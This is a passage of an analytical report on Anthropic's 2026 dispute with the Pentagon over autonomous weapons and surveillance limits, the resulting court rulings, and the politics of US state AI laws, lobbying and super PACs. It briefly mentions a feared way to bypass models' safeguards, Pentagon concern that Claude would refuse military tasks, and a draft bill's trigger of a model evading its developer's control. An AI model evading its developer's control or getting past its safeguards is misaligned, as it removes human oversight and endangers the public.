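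### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was willing to do military work. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always excluded two uses. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defends each exclusion on different grounds.

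One point of dispute was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted that such weapons might become necessary, but argued that current AI was too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

Amodei also objected to mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and can do so for the whole population. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance that worried him.

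Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the limits existed only in the contract.

### How the dispute unfolded

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two exceptions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

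On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. By then Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying the new military network, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company’s AI* (2026).

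On February 26, Amodei publicly refused. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon followed within hours.

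OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance on March 2. The Pentagon formally applied the label to Anthropic on March 3, and on March 5 told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post he had written on the night of the ban. He also offered the military continued use of Claude at a nominal price during the changeover.

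### What the label does

The ban Hegseth announced went much further than the law allowed. If contractors had obeyed it, a company that made parts for the army could not have used Claude to answer its customers' questions. At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer agreed that the ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

The label rests on two laws that let the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of sensitive computer systems. It stops Anthropic from supplying those systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The government's lawyer accepted that, under the first law, a contractor could still use Claude for unrelated work, and could even use Anthropic's coding tool to write software for a national security system.

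Hegseth's threat hurt Anthropic's business even though it had no legal force. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and within days deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars were delayed. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's exceptions. But the published contract begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow are narrower than the red lines.

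| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract, including the March changes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
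| Means of enforcement | Contract terms | Contract terms, OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only use and cleared staff |

The condition attached to the weapons clause matters because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published extract, however, only the directive on testing autonomous systems has a date, not the sentence that limits autonomous weapons.

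OpenAI relies more on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. It also runs filters that it can update, and employees with security clearance monitor the work. These controls could be better than a contract term that the supplier cannot check, but that depends on how much of the classified work OpenAI's staff can see and what they would do about a violation. Outsiders cannot judge either of these.

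The original wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that Sam Altman had approached the Pentagon to change the wording after a public backlash, and that neither side had yet formally signed the new language. The addition covers personal data bought from companies, the gap in the law that Amodei had described four days before OpenAI announced the change. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement.

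The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's changing messages that week raised more questions about how far it would go for the government. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered". He thought the new language dealt with them but said people should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies, TechRadar reported.

### Two courts, two answers

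Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocks the label and the wider bans | April 8: leaves the label in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: the government acted illegally | September 25: the label is lawful, by two votes to one |

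In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had not treated the same restrictions as a security risk. Its officials kept negotiating after the ban and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin thought nobody would behave this way towards a company they truly suspected of sabotage. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

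The appeals court considered a narrower question, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude once it was running on military systems, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

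Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection exposes a weakness in the majority's test, which could cover almost any AI company that limits how the military uses its products, because any supplier that trains an AI model could change it.

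On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *Lawfare*, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three earlier major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies can still use Claude.

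### Relations with the government since the ban

The government still deals with Anthropic where it needs the company. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, described Anthropic's Mythos as a separate national security matter because the model is so good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. By August, officials were discussing its use in several sensitive areas.

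The government also showed that it could hurt Anthropic without using its purchasing power. On June 12 it issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including those who work at Anthropic, from using the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, so the order may have been unrelated to the contract dispute.

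Michael repeated on November 20, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The limits he described are much wider than the two exceptions over which the talks failed. They may match Anthropic's earlier terms, but according to the August ruling, it was undisputed that the company had agreed to give up most of those.

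OpenAI has stayed on better terms with the Pentagon than Anthropic has, while publicly maintaining its red lines. It restated them in July and now supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zier, who leads OpenAI's work on these limits, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.

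### Is refusal pointless?

The substitution argument is correct if a rival steps in immediately and on the terms the customer wanted. Suppose a refused use would do 100 units of harm a year. With such a rival, refusing prevents none of it, but if finding a new supplier takes six months, refusing prevents 50 units. If the publicity also leads the new supplier to accept limits that remove a fifth of the harm, refusing prevents another 20 units in each later year.

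The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude. In September it expected to finish moving its classified AI work to other models by October, about seven months after the ban (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the meantime, the military used Claude in the Iran war. But the delay affected work that Anthropic was willing to do. It does not show that the Pentagon had to wait for the two uses Anthropic refused, since it already had other suppliers.

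There is better evidence that Anthropic's refusal changed the contract terms. Anthropic had made purchased data a public issue, and within days OpenAI's contract addressed it. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If Anthropic had quietly accepted "all lawful uses", OpenAI would have had less reason to ask for additional terms.

OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's new terms before Anthropic's deadline, according to *Anthropic refuses Pentagon’s new terms*, a republished Verge article. If one supplier sets fewer limits than the others, the Pentagon can give it the work they refuse. Better terms at OpenAI then help only if OpenAI's models are good enough that the Pentagon does not want a less restrictive supplier.

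Refusal also brings the company both losses and gains. Anthropic expected its public-sector revenue to be small compared with the rest of its business. Even $500 million a year would be less than 1% of the roughly $68 billion a year implied by its revenue from July to September. Anthropic estimates its total losses to be much higher, at billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it had a reason to make the figure large while it was suing.

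The surge in Claude downloads after the refusal brought in little money directly, and most of Anthropic's later growth probably came from business customers. But the dispute did not stop that growth, and investors bought Anthropic's shares in November at a record valuation for the company.

An unusual number of employees at rival companies took Anthropic's side. Townhall reported that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed a public appeal during the dispute. Employees of the same two companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They acted in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers. Companies compete hard for such people, so managers have a reason to ask for limits even when the customer does not want them.

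### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, argued in court that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials. It added that a supplier able to withhold or alter a vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm.

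Michael said, for example, that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to have one of the limits waived. He argued that an officer facing an incoming attack could not wait for a company to answer. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in military operations and had proposed contract language to rule that out. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its two exceptions.

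The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei accepted from the start that it could. But the argument does not justify punishing Anthropic for declining. It also depends on elected officials having set the limits, and Congress has left much of this open. The rules on autonomous weapons are largely the Pentagon's own policy, and no law requires a warrant for the purchases of personal data that Amodei described. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon therefore writes some of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A law covering both uses would address the government's objection and Anthropic's, and it would bind every supplier equally.

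### Competition or the power of one buyer?

The Pentagon, not a rival company, demanded that limits be removed. No company had to offer "any lawful use" to win the work until Hegseth required it of everyone. Competitive pressure alone also does not explain how the companies responded. Anthropic had more to lose than Google because it had no advertising business to support it, yet it refused the condition, while Google's Gemini was already on the Pentagon's new platform.

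Competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth could do without Claude because he had other vendors, and he said so. If all four suppliers had insisted on the same two exceptions, he would have had to accept them, go without the best models, or use the Defense Production Act. The Act meant that Anthropic would not have been safe from pressure even without competitors, and a government has more reason to compel a supplier it cannot replace.

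An ordinary customer that is turned down can take away only its own business, which here meant a contract worth at most $200 million. Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic further by trying to take away the business of every other agency and every defence contractor. Although Anthropic's competitors stood to gain customers, OpenAI told the government that it opposed the label, and trade groups including CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, filed a brief on Anthropic's side. The competitors evidently feared that the government could do the same to them.

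Anthropic could withstand the Pentagon's pressure because it had so many private customers. A company that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse, whatever its principles. The nearly free offers that AI companies made in 2025 were meant to make the government a bigger customer for all of them.

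## The fight over US state AI laws and the money behind it

Congress has left the safety of frontier models largely to the states, and the limits on military AI largely to the Pentagon. Since 2023, AI companies have argued over what the states may require and whether the federal government should overrule them. Anthropic and OpenAI have usually disagreed, and donors connected to each have fought over seats in Congress. Because the two companies sell much the same product, their dispute is a good test of whether a company's market position determines its politics.

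### From a call for licences to state laws

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety rules. OpenAI wanted smaller companies and open-source projects to be exempt. Congress never created the agency, and state legislators began to write their own bills.

The most ambitious state AI bill was California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said in August 2024 that Congress should make such rules, but Congress was not close to making any. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his own company, xAI. Anthropic objected at first to letting the state sue developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener removed most of that power, and Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed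 its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required companies to disclose their safety practices. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying that AI advances "won’t wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt companies that already followed comparable federal or European rules. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version close to California's. By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of the New York law but still asked for a federal one.

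| Law | Outcome | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | For models costing over $100 million to train: a written safety plan, the ability to shut the model down, outside audits |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety policies and risk analyses, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Similar disclosures, with incident reports within 72 hours |

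In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic also helped pass a similar law in Illinois, SB 315. He argued that disclosure was no longer enough, and called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

### Attempts to overrule the states

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the ban, which annoyed White House officials. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

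President Trump then tried to bypass Congress with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

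An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can raise the cost of defending one. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's. The Justice Department merged its task force into a larger one in the autumn, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

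The main bill in Congress came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

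On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan announced a version with "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. For example, if Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York could still require them within 72 hours. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month. Senators from both parties have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed either bill, and Trump could veto them if it did.

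The industry's main argument for preemption is that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said at a debate on December 1 that conflicting rules would hurt small businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can test different approaches while Congress does nothing. He opposed even a temporary override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

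The tech trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that most of this gain is extra tax revenue, on the assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption. The count includes AI laws of every kind, not just those on frontier safety. State laws on frontier safety conflict little so far, because New York's closely resembles California's.

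### Does a company's market position predict its politics?

If companies followed only their commercial interests, closed-model developers, which keep their models on their own servers, should welcome safety rules that open-weight developers find hard to follow. An open-weight developer publishes its model for anyone to download, so it cannot monitor users or withdraw the model later. Chip makers should oppose anything that slows the building of new models, and investors should want few rules for the companies they own.

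| Place in the market | Company or group | State safety laws | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developer | Anthropic | Qualified support for SB 1047; backed SB 53 and RAISE | Opposed the ten-year ban; would accept preemption by a strong federal law |
| Closed-model developer | OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; asked for exemptions from SB 53 | In favour |
| Closed-model developer | Google | Opposed SB 1047 | In favour |
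| Open-weight developer | Meta, with its Llama models | Opposed SB 1047 | In favour |
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Objected to state-by-state regulation | In favour |
| Investor | Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047 | In favour, and paid for campaigns |
| Small companies | Start-ups | Many opposed SB 1047, a few supported it | Trade groups ask for it on their behalf |

Market position predicts the views of Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, but not those of the closed-model developers. OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, although they would have gained as much as Anthropic from a law that burdened open-weight rivals. Market position doesn't predict Musk's position either. He supported SB 1047 while xAI challenged a Colorado law, but the two positions could be consistent because the Colorado law dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems.

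OpenAI's stance on regulation also changed faster than its market position. It asked for licences in 2023 and opposed a weaker form of control 15 months later. One possible reason is that supporting a federal agency that is still a distant prospect places no immediate obligations on a company, while a bill on a governor's desk may soon bind it. How a company responds to a bill that could pass is therefore better evidence of its interests than its testimony about what Congress should do.

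The two companies plausibly differed because of their beliefs, given why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Reputation may also have mattered, since Anthropic sells to businesses that want a supplier they can trust. The laws may also have required fewer changes at Anthropic because it already published much of what they require. But OpenAI published a safety framework too, so SB 53 would hardly have put it at a disadvantage to Anthropic. Rivalry between the two explains little of their disagreement, except to the extent that Anthropic used its support for regulation to distinguish itself.

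### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

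The companies' own filings for the quarter add up to $5.79 million, less than the $7.5 million reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Infobae attributed the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method, which makes the companies hard to compare but does not fully explain why the combined figure is higher. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent more than any of them. The second-quarter figures in the table come from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

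| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

Anthropic has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in every quarter of 2026 so far. In the first quarter, it spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). These totals cover much more than state laws. Anthropic's latest filing also lists chip exports, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres, while OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

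The sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue in the third quarter, so it could have afforded to spend far more. AI developers are not the only ones lobbying. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations, many of them start-ups, hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026. Groups that fear AI also spend heavily. Bloomberg Government found that a society representing songwriters and music publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did in 2025.

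### The super PACs

Election spending was much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, supports candidates who want a single, light national standard for AI. Super PACs are political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that another $100 million had ties to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, although OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped to conceive it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that one of the group's two leaders is Zac Moffatt, whose consulting firm ran Meta's campaign against TikTok.

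Public First, the rival network, supports candidates who want stricter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm. Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, though many news outlets assumed it would pay for campaign advertisements.

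The gift could still help with elections indirectly. Under the usual reading of tax law, such a non-profit must keep election work below half of its spending, so spending $20 million on educating the public lets it spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. Dario Amodei also gave his own money to the network.

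Meta concentrated on state politics, where legislators were writing most of the AI rules. It announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft used only ordinary corporate committees, which give limited amounts to candidates of both parties.

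NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and Public First spent over $63 million. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so this difference is weak evidence of which group was more effective, and the contested races are more informative.

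| Candidate and race | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, House primary, New York | $8 million against | $15 million for | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, House primary, North Carolina | – | over $1.6 million for | Won |
| Scott Wiener, House, California | – | $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Darline Graham, Senate, South Carolina | over $4.1 million for | – | Lost |
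| Byron Donalds, governor, Florida | over $2 million for | – | Won, but came to favour state AI rules |

Bores wrote the RAISE Act, and his defeat was Leading the Future's best-known success. But the side that spent almost twice as much lost that race, so money alone cannot explain the result. The campaign also hurt the winning side, because OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. As in the Pentagon dispute, the need to retain employees restrained a company's leaders, even though Brockman was spending his own money.

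Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's original AI law, will both enter the House in January. Public First helped them, but so did public opinion and a strong year for Democrats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks largely withdrew from direct support for candidates in the general election.

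The money may still matter in Congress, where opponents of a bill need to stop it at only one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network also supported Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He introduced the FRONTIER Act weeks later.

### The charge of regulatory capture

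In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of harming start-ups. Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the regulated companies rather than the public.

The argument begins with fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and reports, Anthropic would pay about 0.015% of its yearly revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay 10% and might never enter the market. The law would be another case of raising rivals' costs.

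Cheap Chinese models give American developers a stronger motive to support strict safety laws. In September 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed ones. A law that let the government block models without strong safeguards could remove open-weight competitors, because users can strip the safeguards from models they download. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, said American companies were asking for a slowdown at a "very suspicious" time. She and other experts in the article also thought the companies' safety concerns were real. Regulatory capture can happen even when those concerns are sincere. If a company's staff propose ten safety rules in good faith, its managers may put their effort into the three that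 hurt competitors.

SB 53's size limit answers much of the argument about start-ups, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. For a developer at that threshold, a $10 million cost would be 2% of revenue, and a smaller company would avoid most of it. Amodei made this point in reply to Sacks and added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption does not settle the question of open-weight rivals, but SB 53 gives Anthropic little protection from those rivals because it requires disclosure and does not ban risky models. The charge of seeking protection from rivals is stronger against the licences that OpenAI proposed in 2023 and the blocking power that Amodei wanted in 2026.

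Sacks's theory also fits poorly with who opposed the laws. If SB 1047 would have protected established companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI should have welcomed it, since they were all bigger than Anthropic and could have borne the fixed costs more easily. Supporting state laws also lost Anthropic goodwill in a White House that later showed how much it could damage the company. Many supporters had nothing to sell, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both backed SB 1047.

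Companies can also capture policy by keeping it weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that companies would secure no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. These counts reflect what a small group of experts noticed and don't measure how often any channel changed a law.

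*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence on whether companies influence policy through the information they give officials. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments cited less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies won by overwhelming officials with technical material. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture policy through public comments alone, but it did not cover private meetings, where a company's technical knowledge may count for more.

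### Anthropic's draft bill

A bill that Anthropic wrote itself offers a better test of its motives than its support for other people's. Politico published the company's draft on October 16, 2026. Developers of frontier models would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and let independent evaluators examine them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described how the government could then stop a dangerous model:

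1. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department finds an imminent risk and reports it within 72 hours. The developer may pay the evaluator, but not according to the result.
2. Commerce decides whether the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
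3. Commerce asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal department or official may do so.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Those rules make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which Anthropic helped pass.

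Two features of Anthropic's draft bill count against Sacks's version of the regulatory capture argument. The bill would make it hard for the government to block models, which would protect competitors' models as well as Anthropic's. A company trying to shut out cheap rivals would want blocking to be easy. The bill's duties would also fall on large developers, not start-ups.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill fits much better with the other account, in which companies keep regulation weak. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, objected that the bill would require a judge to consider the harm to the developer of suspending a model, but not the harm of leaving it in use. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected these and other criticisms and concluded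 that the company had put its business interests ahead of safety.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's proposals of four months earlier. Amodei's June essay proposed a power to block models over four kinds of risk, including automated AI research, which the draft left out. The essay also proposed that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators, while the draft only required them to register. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This developer's bill would have created the same conflict of interest that affected New York's garages and the credit rating agencies.

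Anthropic had a reason unrelated to competitors to limit the government's power, because the June export-control order had kept its two best models switched off for almost three weeks. Bullock, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, suggested that someone who took safety seriously might still hesitate to give broad emergency powers to a president who disliked a particular AI company. This explains the judge and the high threshold, but not why the bill would restrict the states, which had not threatened Anthropic.

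Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft was meant for discussion and left out things the company wanted. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that any preemption should be narrow and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and rules on a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also noted that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law without preemption. In November Amodei published a new set of principles for legislation.

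The draft may therefore have been an opening offer to a Republican Congress that was about to lose power. But it resembles Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in 2024, when the company also wanted the government to have less power to act before harm occurs. Anthropic has consistently supported disclosure, but has been more cautious about rules that could stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI and Google would have the same reason for caution, so this part of Anthropic's politics does not depend on rivalry with them.

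### Do large companies lobby more because they dominate?

Because companies share interests of this kind, market concentration may drive political spending more than competition does. Suppose a weaker law would be worth a total of $100 million to ten equal companies, and the campaign to win it would cost $15 million. Each company would gain $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. If two of them merged, the new company would gain $20 million, enough to justify paying for the campaign itself.

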